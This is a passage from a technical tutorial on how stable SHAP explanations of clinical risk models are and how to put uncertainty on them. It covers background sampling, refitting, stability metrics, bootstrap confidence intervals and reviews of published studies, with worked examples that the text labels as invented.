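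SHAP values also vary with the random choice of background patients, including in the version of TreeSHAP that uses them. A developer can remove this randomness by using every eligible patient, if computing time allows, but someone still has to decide which population is eligible.

Refitting changes the model itself. Neural networks start training from random weights, and random forests give each tree a random sample of patients. A new random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws) therefore produces a somewhat different model from the same data. A new sample of patients adds more variation. A logistic regression and a boosted tree model may also predict about equally well while relying on different predictors.

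| Source of change | What the developer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of predictor sets | Use TreeSHAP, or try every set | Nothing |
| Sampling of background patients | Use all eligible patients | The choice of population |
| New seed in training | Average several fitted models | Small differences between averages |
| New development patients | Collect more data | Variation that shrinks as the data grow |
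| Model type | Compare several types | A choice between models that may perform equally well |

Fixing every seed makes a figure reproducible because the software repeats the same draw each time, but does not make the explanation more stable. Another seed might still have ranked a different predictor first.

### Measuring a change

Suppose a developer explains one patient's predicted risk of death twice, using a different random sample of background patients each time. The SHAP values are in percentage points.

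| Predictor | Run 1 | Rank | Run 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 8.0 | 1 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Age | 3.2 | 2 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Blood pressure | 3.1 | 3 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Urea | 3.0 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Ventilation | 2.9 | 5 | 3.3 | 2 |

No SHAP value changed by more than 0.4 points between runs, but two of the top three predictors changed. How different the runs look therefore depends on whether we compare their SHAP values or their top predictors.

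The Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. Here it is √(0² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.62 points, which is very small compared with the values' total of 20.2 points.

The top-three Jaccard distance ignores the sizes and compares the two lists of names:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (predictors in both lists) / (predictors in either list)

Identical lists have a distance of 0, and lists with nothing in common have a distance of 1. Only lactate is in both lists and five predictors are in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the lists differed in only one of their three predictors, the distance would be 0.5. Many papers report the fraction itself (here 1/5) as a similarity.

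Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also takes account of order and gives more weight to the top of the list. It compares the top one, then the top two, and so on, each time recording the proportion A that the lists share. In the example these proportions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4 and 1. The version that Hwang and colleagues use combines them as

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pˡ⁻¹ Aₗ + pᵈ

where l is the depth, d is the number of predictors and p = 1 − 1/d. With five predictors p is 0.8 and the result is 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings. The score is fairly high because lactate came first both times.

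A fourth option is a rank correlation over the whole list, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, which runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Spearman's correlation is only 0.10 in this example, which understates the agreement, but with many predictors it tends to overstate it. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between different model types across 47 features, because most features had little importance in all of the models. Their top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.44, or about three features in common.

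The right measure of stability depends on what the reader will see. A doctor looking at the bars would learn from both runs that lactate stands out and the other four predictors contribute about equally. If an application listed only the names of the top three predictors, the same doctor would get a different explanation from each run.

### Rerunning SHAP on the same model

Hwang and colleagues call this problem explanation multiplicity, where one prediction has several valid but substantively different explanations. They tested five model types (a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks) on four datasets. For each person, they ran SHAP five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The main results use Kernel SHAP, even for the tree models.

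To judge whether a difference was large, they generated random explanations and measured how far apart those were. For distances, they divided a total of 40 percentage points among the predictors at random. For rankings, they took one shared list and shuffled it slightly. The percentage of real comparisons that exceeded the reference distance rounded to zero for every dataset and model. The top-three lists were much less stable:

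| Dataset | People explained | Comparisons above the top-three reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% |
| German Credit | 198 | 28% |
| US income | 9,192 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% |

These are the highest figures for random background samples, and all four come from the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data.

The results for distances and rankings differ partly because their thresholds differ. For the diabetes data, the formula for random explanations gives a distance threshold of about 12 percentage points, which only a large shift in SHAP values would exceed. Replacing a single predictor in the top three was enough to exceed the ranking threshold. The 30% therefore means that at least one of the top three predictors changed in 30% of comparisons, possibly through a harmless swap between third and fourth place.

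In the diabetes data, the predictor with the largest average SHAP value across a person's five runs ranked first in about 96–97% of individual runs, but the leading predictor still varied across the five runs for 9 of the 79 people (11.4%). In the Give Me Some Credit data, which concern missed loan payments, the predictor with the largest average ranked first in only 70% of runs, and two runs had different leading predictors 43% of the time. These differences were in first place, so swaps near the bottom of a top-three list cannot explain them.

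An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. The FT-Transformer gave one loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the top three predictors were the amount requested, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account status and credit history. No predictor was in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

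Diabetes is the only medical dataset of the four. It has 392 patients, all women of Pima heritage, and eight predictors, so its results are weak evidence about a hospital model with dozens of correlated blood tests. An additional experiment was closer to that situation, using 420 patients from a heart rhythm dataset and 278 predictors. The top three predictors changed in 78% to 84% of comparisons, and the leading predictor changed in 34% to 38%. Kernel SHAP could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of predictors in this experiment, so both kinds of sampling contributed to these changes.

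In the small diabetes dataset, the effect of the background sample can be isolated. Its eight predictors form only 256 sets, and Kernel SHAP evaluated them all, so the variation came from the background sample. When the researchers used all 313 training patients as the background, the top three predictors changed in 0% of comparisons after rounding. German Credit has 16 predictors, which form more than 65,000 sets, and Kernel SHAP evaluated 1,024 of them. With the full background, the top three still changed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks.

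Conditional SHAP values did not solve the problem either. On the diabetes data, two runs gave the same top three predictors in 84% of comparisons with conditional values and 77% with marginal ones. Conditional values require an estimate of how unknown predictors depend on known ones, and making that estimate also involves random sampling.

### How many background patients, and which ones

Using more background patients reduces the random error in a SHAP value. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many background patients should cut the variance of a SHAP value to about a tenth and its standard deviation to about a third.

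In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) found roughly this pattern in intensive care data. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 measurements, using 44,918 admissions to a Boston hospital. They then drew 100 random backgrounds of each size from 100 to 1,000 patients and used each one to explain the same 13,476 admissions. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 patients reduced the variance of the SHAP values by 80% to 96%, depending on the predictor.

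The rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters of about five predictors and measured how much each quarter overlapped between two runs, where 1 means that the quarter contained the same predictors in both.

| Part of the ranking | 100 background patients | 1,000 background patients |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| Second quarter | 0.787 | 0.855 |
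| Third quarter | 0.832 | 0.911 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.950 | 0.993 |

The middle of the ranking was the least stable. Predictors there can move up or down, and their importance is often similar, like age, blood pressure, urea and ventilation in the example. These global rankings are averaged over thousands of admissions, so an individual patient's list would probably vary more. The exact order of predictors was also harder to reproduce than the quarter of the ranking each one fell in. On a score that compares neighbouring pairs, where 1 means the same order, the average was 0.43 with 100 background patients and 0.64 with 1,000.

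Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background patients. Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a run with 100 to work out the largest background that the available time allows. In Hwang and colleagues' credit data, the top three variables still changed in 19% of comparisons with 1,600 background rows, down from 49% with 100. A developer should therefore rerun SHAP at the chosen size to check that it is large enough.

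Changing the mix of patients in the background can change the ranking of predictors too. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, also used data from the Boston hospital. They compared a random background, in which 8.8% of patients had died, with one in which half had died. The ranking changed, although the most and least important predictors mostly kept their places.

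Liu and colleagues recommend the balanced version. With it, several dots in the beeswarm plot that had gone against the general trend, such as one for an older patient whose age appeared to lower the risk, now followed it. Neural networks built from only the top-ranked predictors also discriminated better when the ranking came from balanced data. Neither result shows that the balanced values explain the original model more accurately. A dot that goes against the trend may reflect a real interaction in the model, and a predictor can be useful in a new model without being important in the old one. The balanced background also compares each patient with a group in which half die, a comparison that a doctor on the unit rarely wants.

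### Refitting the model

Variation that comes from the model itself remains whichever background is chosen. Hwang and colleagues measured the effects of the model and the background separately, changing the training seed in one set of runs and the background sample in another. The training seed generally mattered more on the two small datasets, diabetes and German Credit, while the background sample mattered more on the two large ones. Changing the seed left the development data unchanged, so these results do not show how much the explanations would vary if the model were developed on different patients.

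In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) refitted neural networks on bootstrap samples. One of their datasets, from the Framingham Heart Study, had six predictors of coronary heart disease for 4,434 people: sex, age, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. They compared the SHAP rankings of 20 refitted networks. The two blood pressure measurements ranked highest in one network, lower in others and at the bottom in some.

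Correlation between the two measurements may explain part of this. Suppose diastolic pressure is always 60% of systolic pressure. One model adds 0.03 to the log-odds for each unit of systolic pressure and doesn't use diastolic, while another adds 0.05 for each unit of diastolic and doesn't use systolic. Both give the same prediction for a patient with a pressure of 160/96. If the population averages 130/78, the SHAP value for systolic pressure in the first model is 0.03 × 30 = 0.9, and the SHAP value for diastolic pressure in the second is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9. Combining the two measurements into a single bar for blood pressure would make the explanations identical. However, it would not solve the problem of a network that ranked both measurements at the bottom.

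The predictions varied as well, and since SHAP values add up to the prediction, they have to change when it does. In the Framingham data, a conventionally trained network's predicted risks differed from the median of the bootstrap networks by 8.8 percentage points on average. To reduce this, Matijevic and Yau added a penalty to the training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average |log(model's risk) − log(bootstrap network's risk)|

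The number λ sets how strongly training pulls the model towards the bootstrap networks. The penalty reduced the average difference to 5.7 points in the Framingham data and from 5.9 to 1.9 points in GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatment. The AUC changed little.

The rank correlation between the SHAP values of the penalised and conventional networks was high for Framingham (0.92 or 0.97, in different parts of the article) and for GUSTO-I (0.86 or 0.89), but only 0.53 for SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients. A high correlation shows that the penalty changed the explanation little, but not that the explanation would change less if someone developed the penalised model again on other patients.

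Averaging all 200 bootstrap networks gave even more stable predictions than the penalty did. Matijevic and Yau argue that this sacrifices interpretability because the networks use the predictors differently, but the objection is weaker than it looks for marginal SHAP values. If all the networks use the same background, the additivity property means that the averaged model's SHAP values on the probability scale are the averages of the individual networks' values. The averaged model therefore has one explanation, although calculating it takes more time.

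Some clinical studies report very stable rankings after refitting or resampling. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* used diabetes data from the same Pima population and compared global rankings across five cross-validation folds. Glucose and body mass index were the top two predictors in every fold, and the average Kendall correlation for the top five was 0.88. This is consistent with Hwang and colleagues' results, because averaging over many patients smooths out changes in individual explanations. A global ranking can therefore stay steady even when one patient's top three predictors change. Five-fold cross-validation is also a weak test of stability, since any two training sets share three quarters of their patients.

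*Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* drew 100 bootstrap samples from 165 training patients, and each of the leading five predictors stayed in the top five in at least 98 of them. The paper describes recomputing the SHAP values in each sample but does not mention refitting the model. If the model was not refitted, the result shows only that the top five depended little on which children were used to compute the SHAP values. The test would then leave out the variation from refitting, which is the largest source, and a small study can easily look stable without it.

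How much an explanation changes between training runs depends on the type of model. In the freight study, 20 gradient-boosted models trained with different seeds had an average top-five similarity of 0.80, and random forests had 0.76, but neural networks had only 0.38. These figures may not carry over to hospitals, but they are a reason for developers of neural networks to check explanations from more than one training run.

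### Other model types and other hospitals

In *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used eight types of model to predict acute kidney injury in data from 44,324 patients at a hospital in China. The rank correlations between the models' SHAP importances ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.759 to 0.953, so some of the disagreement probably arose because the weaker models missed patterns that the stronger ones found.

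Xu and colleagues dealt with the disagreement by voting, keeping seven predictors that ranked in the top ten of at least four of the eight models. Voting helps identify predictors whose importance does not depend on one algorithm, but the votes are not independent evidence because all the models learned from the same hospital's records. A coding error or a local treatment habit could raise the same predictor's rank in every model.

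Equally accurate models can also rank features differently. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites earlier work on cancer gene-expression data in which different kinds of classifier reached similar accuracy with substantially different top-ranked genes. It adds that the range of settings developers try while tuning a model can determine which genes they report. With thousands of correlated genes, many short lists of genes predict about equally well, so a high rank for one gene is weak evidence that it matters more than the others.

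A fair comparison of model types has to keep the rest of the procedure the same, because a change in the background sample could otherwise look like a difference between models. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* used the same predictors, preprocessing and background sampling for five neural network designs.

Differences in explanations between hospitals are harder to interpret, because the correct explanation may differ too. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, developed a gradient-boosted model of acute kidney injury in one US health system and tested it in five others. For moderate to severe injury, its AUC was 0.81 on later patients from the original system and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere. Refitting the model at each site improved discrimination,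 and the refitted models differed in which predictors were most important. Song and colleagues attribute the loss of performance to differences in risk factors between the populations. A survey, *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, describes only an association between the two.

A difference in SHAP rankings between hospitals could come from the patients, local treatment, how each hospital records its data, or chance. To estimate how much is due to chance, researchers can refit the model several times on data from one hospital. If the ranking changes as much within a hospital as between hospitals, researchers have little reason to look for a clinical cause.

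A change of outcome can have the same effect. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease* (Guillén and Frias-Martinez, 2026) compared models that diagnose cognitive impairment with models that predict it four years ahead. The abstract gives rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.94, but the detailed results include one of 0.39, for distinguishing normal cognition from mild impairment. A low correlation here is not necessarily a fault, since the signs of present impairment may not be the best predictors of future decline.

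### A single score for reliability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index, which turns the average change in an explanation into a score:

index = 1 / (1 + average change)

A score of 1 means that nothing changed. The index has versions for four properties: an explanation should change little when the inputs contain small measurement errors, when two inputs carry the same information, when developers retrain or update the model, and when the data shift slightly between sources or over time.

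The index depends on the units. In the example with lactate and four similar predictors, the two runs were 0.62 percentage points apart, or 0.0062 as a probability. The same pair of explanations has an index of 0.62 when the distance is in percentage points and 0.994 when it is a probability. Sengupta and colleagues found that different distance measures ranked explanation methods in nearly the same order, so the index can compare methods within one study. However, there is no fixed cutoff above which a hospital could call an explanation reliable, and the index can be close to 1 even when the top three predictors change order.

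The test for duplicate inputs is also strict for SHAP. If a model gives equal weight to a patient's height in inches and in centimetres, SHAP might assign 5 points to each. If one copy is then removed and the model is refitted, the other gets 10. The index compares the 5 with the 10 and records a change. It would record no change if it added the two original bars together, because height's total is 10 in both models.

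Sengupta and colleagues tested the index on brain-wave recordings, movement sensors, Norwegian electricity demand and photographs. They report widespread failures in common methods, including SHAP, but none of the models predicted clinical risk. The individual scores need caution because one of the average changes reported for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for a change measured as a distance.

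The study's most useful result for clinical work came from an artificial explanation that was the same for every input. It got a perfect score for stability over time but was useless for choosing predictive inputs, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about zero.

### Stable but wrong

Using K-means clustering to summarise the background as a few cluster centres creates the same problem in a less obvious way. Hwang and colleagues found that K-means greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations could still differ from those that used the full training data as background. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with K-means, but in only 6% with random samples of the same size.

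This can happen in the potassium model from earlier, where a patient with high potassium has a SHAP value of zero against the full background. If K-means reduces the background to one central patient, who has normal potassium, the SHAP value becomes +10 points in every run. The +10 is correct as a comparison with a patient who has normal potassium, but wrong as a comparison with the hospital's patients. Using more clusters reduces the error, and a developer can check its size by recalculating a few explanations with the full background.

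An explanation can also be stable because the model makes the same mistake each time. The original bladder cancer model's SHAP values for carcinoma in situ almost always pointed in the wrong direction, so running SHAP again would only have repeated the error.

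## Putting confidence intervals on SHAP values

The meaning of a confidence interval on a SHAP value depends on what the developer allows to vary. The interval may cover only simulation error, which arises when software samples predictor sets or background patients to estimate one patient's SHAP value. It may cover sampling error in an average, such as the mean absolute SHAP value over a test set. Both intervals treat the model as fixed. An interval for refitting uncertainty covers how much the SHAP values would change if the developer rebuilt the model using data from other patients.

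The table gives invented intervals for lactate in an intensive care model, in percentage points.

| Uncertainty | Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | One patient's SHAP value, model fixed | 8.0 | 7.4 to 8.6 | More background patients or predictor sets |
| Patient sampling | Mean absolute SHAP, model fixed | 5.0 | 4.7 to 5.3 | More patients to explain |
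| Refitting | The same patient's SHAP value, model rebuilt | 8.0 | 2.9 to 13.4 | More development patients |

For the first row, the software compared the patient with 400 background patients one at a time. The 400 SHAP values for lactate had an average of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 6. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual formula for the interval:

estimate ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of samples)

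In this example, the interval for error from sampling background patients is 8.0 ± 0.6. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that if each comparison also samples its predictor sets at random, the same approach covers the error from sampling both patients and predictor sets. With 40,000 background patients the interval would shrink to 8.0 ± 0.06, but the refitting interval would still run from 2.9 to 13.4. The refitting interval can be the narrower of the two when a large dataset makes the refitted models almost identical and the developer uses only 100 background patients.

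For logistic regression, confidence intervals for SHAP values on the log-odds scale can be calculated without simulation. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 0.05 per year gave a 70-year-old a SHAP value of +1.0 for age against a background average of 50. If the coefficient has a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.09, the SHAP value has an interval of 0.2 to 1.8. A 50-year-old's SHAP value is 0 with a zero-width interval, even though the age coefficient is just as uncertain.

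Simulation error is the easiest of the three to estimate, and *Probabilistic Shapley Value Modeling and Inference* (2024) points out that existing methods mainly deal with it. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) uses how fast the error shrinks to predict how many samples a run will need. In an example in *Shapley Values* (2025), a theoretical formula for the error was already very accurate with 256 samples. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) reduces the error by correcting each estimate with a related quantity that can be calculated exactly.

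Bootstrap intervals can cover different sources of uncertainty. For example, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) traces the built-in bootstrap in the R package shapr to a procedure that redraws predictor sets, not patients. One sentence in the methods can make clear which uncertainty an interval covers. For example, *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026), which does not use SHAP, states that its bootstrap intervals cover patient sampling with the model and recalibration held fixed, and it reports variation between simulation runs separately.

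### Inference for the true mean absolute SHAP

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) derives a confidence interval for the mean absolute SHAP of the true risk, not of a fitted model. The true risk is the proportion of patients with given predictor values who have the outcome. Two developers who fit different models to the same population would be estimating the same quantity. The interval describes the population, so a hospital cannot use it to describe the model it has installed.

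The obvious estimate of this number, the average absolute SHAP value from a fitted model, is biased because errors that would cancel in an ordinary average do not cancel in an average of absolute values. Suppose a blood test has nothing to do with the outcome, so its true SHAP value is zero for everyone, but the fitted model gives half the patients +1 point and the other half −1. The ordinary average is still 0, but the mean absolute SHAP is 1 point when it should also be 0. A standard confidence interval would be valid only if the model's error shrank faster, as the sample grows, than any realistic method allows.

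Whitehouse and colleagues remove most of this bias with two corrections. For a pair of patients i and j, they calculate

score = |φ(Xᵢ)| + γ(Xᵢ) × [ψ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) − φ(Xᵢ)] + α(Xⱼ) × [Yⱼ − μ(Xⱼ)]

Here φ(Xᵢ) is the estimated SHAP value for patient i, and ψ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) is the value she would have if patient j were the only background patient. The second term corrects errors in φ. The third corrects errors in the estimated risk μ by comparing it with patient j's actual outcome Y. The weights γ and α also have to be estimated from data. The average score over all pairs, taken in both orders, is the estimate θ̂, and the 95% interval is

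θ̂ ± 1.96 × σ̂ / √n

where n is the number of patients and σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of one patient's influence on the result. With 2,500 patients, an estimate of 4.0 points and a σ̂ of 15, the interval would be 3.4 to 4.6.

Absolute values cause a further difficulty near zero. The graph of |φ| has a corner there, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. The weight γ equals this slope, so a tiny error in a SHAP value close to zero can flip γ from one extreme to the other. Squared SHAP values avoid this because their slope passes smoothly through zero. It would be unrealistic to assume that no patient has a value near zero, since a predictor may be irrelevant for many of them. Whitehouse and colleagues instead replace |φ| with

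|φ| × tanh(β|φ|)

The function tanh is 0 at zero and approaches 1 for large inputs, so it rounds off the corner. With β = 100, a SHAP value of 0.05 stays at 0.05, but a value of 0.005 becomes 0.0023. A smaller β distorts more of the values, but a very large one makes the corner sharp again. The proof requires β to grow with the number of patients, n, but more slowly than √n, which still leaves an analyst with one dataset to choose the value of β.

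The method also needs independent patients and a bounded outcome, which includes any yes-or-no outcome. Non-zero SHAP values must not be concentrated too closely around zero. The estimates of φ, μ, γ and α must come from separate data and become accurate quickly enough as the data grow. Combining one patient's predictor values with another's must produce patients who could exist, a condition violated by the earlier example in which every patient had both ventilation and sedation or neither. If a predictor is irrelevant for everyone, σ is zero and the normal approximation fails, but setting a minimum for σ̂ keeps the interval valid, though sometimes too wide.

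Whitehouse and colleagues used a simulation to test the estimated SHAP values, but not the intervals. They generated data with five correlated predictors, trained neural networks on 500 to 20,000 cases, and compared the estimated SHAP values for one predictor with near-exact ones. They repeated this with six random seeds. When they corrected for errors in the risk model and used all the data in both stages of estimation, the mean squared error fell from 0.681 with 500 cases to 0.141 with 20,000. Without the correction, and with the data split between the stages, it fell from 1.745 to 0.288.

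The correction helped consistently, but part of the gap between those two results comes from reusing the data, which violates the theory's assumptions. The correction also assumed normally distributed predictors, which fits the simulated data better than most hospital records. The paper does not report how often the 95% intervals contained the true mean absolute SHAP value, so the case for using them in samples of clinical size rests on a proof about very large samples.

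### A bootstrap that repeats the whole analysis

A developer can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the explanations depend on the particular patients in the development data. The bootstrap also works for a single patient's SHAP values.

1. Set aside the patients to explain and choose the background patients. Keep both groups the same throughout.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the development patients. If patients have several admissions, draw whole patients and keep all their records, as *ObGynLongBench* (2026) does for its accuracy intervals.
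3. Repeat every step that used the data, including filling in missing values, selecting predictors and tuning. Keep copies of the same patient in the same tuning fold, or the model will be tuned on patients it was trained on.
4. Refit the model, and repeat any recalibration.
5. Calculate SHAP values for the held-out patients on the original scale. A predictor that the selection step dropped gets a value of zero.
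6. Save the SHAP values, ranks, baseline and predicted risks, then go back to step 2.

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's SHAP values across several hundred bootstrap rounds give a 95% interval. Matijevic and Yau cite a recommended minimum of 100 bootstrap models for studying individual predictions. That is enough to estimate a frequency roughly, since a true rate of 90% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, but too few for a precise interval, because each limit would depend on the two or three most extreme models.

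The next table shows invented results from 500 rounds for one patient with a baseline of 12% and a predicted risk of 44%.

| Predictor | SHAP value (points) | 95% interval | Positive | In top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +14.0 | +6.1 to +21.5 | 100% | 97% |
| Age | +9.0 | +3.2 to +14.8 | 99% | 88% |
| Ventilation | +5.0 | −1.9 to +11.8 | 92% | 58% |
| Urea | +4.6 | −2.1 to +11.2 | 91% | 51% |
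| Sodium | −0.6 | −3.1 to +1.9 | 32% | 6% |

Lactate raised this patient's predicted risk in every refitted model, but the upper limit of its interval is more than three times the lower limit. Ventilation ranks third in the original model, but urea was in the top three almost as often across the refitted models, so the data do not support ranking one above the other. Sodium consistently had little effect on this patient's prediction. A patient with a very abnormal sodium level could have a much larger SHAP value for sodium and a wider interval.

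If the background and the held-out patients are fixed, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from choosing them. To include sampling error in an interval on the mean absolute SHAP value, a developer can also redraw the held-out patients in each round.

The bootstrap does not guarantee that 95% of its intervals contain the true value. *FADO* (2026), which describes a method for causal explanations, reports that intervals from 100 bootstrap samples were not calibrated. Wider intervals still tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.90 between the bootstrap standard deviation and the actual error. Developers should also check that the original model's results fall within the range of the refitted models' results. For 87% of patients in Matijevic and Yau's heart attack data, the conventional network's predicted risk was further from the bootstrap median than at least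 95% of the bootstrap networks' predictions. A bootstrap interval would have excluded the conventional network's prediction for most of these patients.

Refitting a slow model hundreds of times may be impractical. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes intervals that need no retraining and tests whether wider intervals correlate with more bootstrap variation. A strong correlation would help a developer find the least certain SHAP values, but it would not make the intervals 95% confidence intervals.

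### What three clinical studies measured

Three 2026 studies repeated their SHAP analyses on resampled data, but none gives a confidence interval for a SHAP value. One is the pneumonia study from the previous section, which predicted which children would need oxygen. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers rehabilitation after hip fracture surgery, and *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* (Salim and Ibrahim, 2026) covers patients with diabetes.

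| Study | Resampling | What it recorded | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 100 bootstrap samples of 165 children | Top-ten membership, variation in mean absolute SHAP, direction | Refitting and retuning, as far as the paper describes |
| Hip fracture | 50 held-out folds from 88 patients, with refitting | Average rank and its spread, top-five membership | Predictor selection and tuning |
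| Readmission | 100 bootstrap samples of 101,766 encounters, with refitting | Top-ten membership | Size and sign of SHAP values, links between one patient's admissions |

*Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* counts a predictor as stable if it is in the top ten in at least 90% of samples and has the same direction in at least 85%. The coefficient of variation of its mean absolute SHAP value (the standard deviation divided by the mean) must also be below 30%. The researchers chose these cut-offs themselves and do not justify them. The 30% limit is generous, since a predictor with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.10 could have a 95% range of about 0.04 to 0.16 and still count as stable.

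The five leading predictors had coefficients of variation of 12% to 18% and the same direction in 94% to 99% of samples. Resampling 165 children could produce that much variation even if the model stayed the same. For example, if the standard deviation of the absolute SHAP values were twice their mean, the coefficient of variation of the mean would be 2/√165, or about 16%.

The fracture study did refit its models. Chen, Huang and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation ten times, training on four folds and calculating TreeSHAP values for the fifth. They filled in missing values separately within each round, but they had already removed correlated predictors using the whole sample, and they kept the model settings fixed. For recovery of daily activities, platelet count was among the top five predictors in 32% of folds with a random forest and 90% with XGBoost. How often a predictor ranks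 in the top five can therefore depend heavily on the choice of algorithm.

Those 50 folds are not independent, so dividing the standard deviation of the ranks by √50 would not give a valid standard error. The overlap between training sets makes the rankings look too stable, while held-out folds of only 17 or 18 patients make them look less stable. Rankings could also be stable even when the models predicted poorly. Bone density, platelet count, sodium and age consistently led the rankings for pain relief, but the models' AUCs were only 0.515 to 0.566.

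In the readmission study, several predictors were in the top ten in all 100 refitted models. A predictor could move between first and tenth place, or switch between raising and lowering the predicted risk, and still be in the top ten every time. Salim and Ibrahim removed the patient identifiers before modelling, so their bootstrap resampled admissions instead of patients. This probably understates the variation, because admissions of the same patient tend to be alike.

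They also calculated intervals for the AUC and Brier score by resampling the calibrated model's predictions 1,000 times, without refitting the model. The AUC of 0.688 was measured on the training data, whereas cross-validation on held-out encounters gave 0.664. With so many encounters, a 95% interval for the AUC extends only about 0.006 on either side, so an interval around 0.688 would exclude the more realistic 0.664.

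### Why the interval is not a significance test

An interval for the mean absolute SHAP can exclude zero even when a predictor is unrelated to the outcome, because absolute values cannot be negative. Suppose a blood test is unrelated to the outcome, but a logistic regression gives it a coefficient of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02. If patients' results are on average 10 units from the mean, the mean absolute SHAP is 0.10 on the log-odds scale. If the coefficients from the bootstrap refits are normally distributed around 0.01 with that standard error, the interval for the mean absolute SHAP runs from about 0.01 to 0.50. The interval for the coefficient is −0.03 to 0.05, which includes zero.

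The interval for a signed SHAP value can include zero, but it doesn't test whether the feature is a risk factor either. A real risk factor's interval can include zero because the patient's value is close to average, or because some refitted models use a correlated measurement instead. In the earlier blood pressure example, age had no association with the disease, but with enough data the interval for age's SHAP value in an 80-year-old would exclude zero.

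Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, offer software that runs significance tests on SHAP values, for instance to check whether their average in a group of patients differs from zero. They wanted to replace arbitrary choices, such as how many predictors to show. Among the biomedical papers they reviewed that did not plot every predictor, only 15% had used a selection method to decide the number. But the tests use only the predictors and their SHAP values, not the outcomes, and they treat the model as fixed.

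Suppose a model has learned a chance difference between the sexes, and the SHAP values for sex in 1,000 men have an average of +0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.0016, so the p-value is far below 0.001. Explaining more men would lower it further without adding any evidence about the outcome. Kim and colleagues intend the software for early exploration, where such tests can help users decide which patterns to look at. They also describe Shapicant, which does test for an association with the outcome, by shuffling the outcomes among patients and comparing the real SHAP values with those from the shuffled data.

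### Why the interval is not about the patient's risk

SHAP values can vary widely between refitted models while the predicted risk stays the same. In the earlier example of systolic and diastolic pressure, each model used only one of the two measurements. If half the refitted models use systolic pressure and half use diastolic, the interval for each SHAP value runs from 0 to 0.9, but the two values always add up to 0.9.

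The opposite happens if the refitted models differ only in their intercepts. Suppose a patient's log-odds SHAP values add up to +1.2 in every model, but the baseline ranges from −2.7 to −1.7. Her SHAP intervals have no width, while her predicted risk ranges from 18% to 38%.

The developer should take the interval for the risk from the percentiles of the predicted risks saved in step 6, rather than add up the limits of the SHAP intervals. In the invented bootstrap results, adding all the lower limits to the 12% baseline gives 14%, and adding all the upper limits gives 73%. The predictors rarely all reach their lower or upper limits in the same model, so the interval for the risk would usually be narrower than 14% to 73%.

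Even that interval covers only the variation between refitted models. If class weighting inflates the risks in every one of them, the interval is centred on a risk that is too high, and refitting the model more times will not correct that.

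## Showing SHAP explanations to clinicians

A clinician who sees a SHAP plot beside a predicted risk may like the plot, trust the model more, follow its advice more often, or make better decisions. The first three can happen without better decisions. In an invented example, a model advises doctors whether to admit each of 100 patients to intensive care. Its advice is right for 80 patients and wrong for 20, and a doctor who rejects the advice does the opposite.

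| | Prediction only | Prediction with SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Agreement with the model | 72 | 88 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
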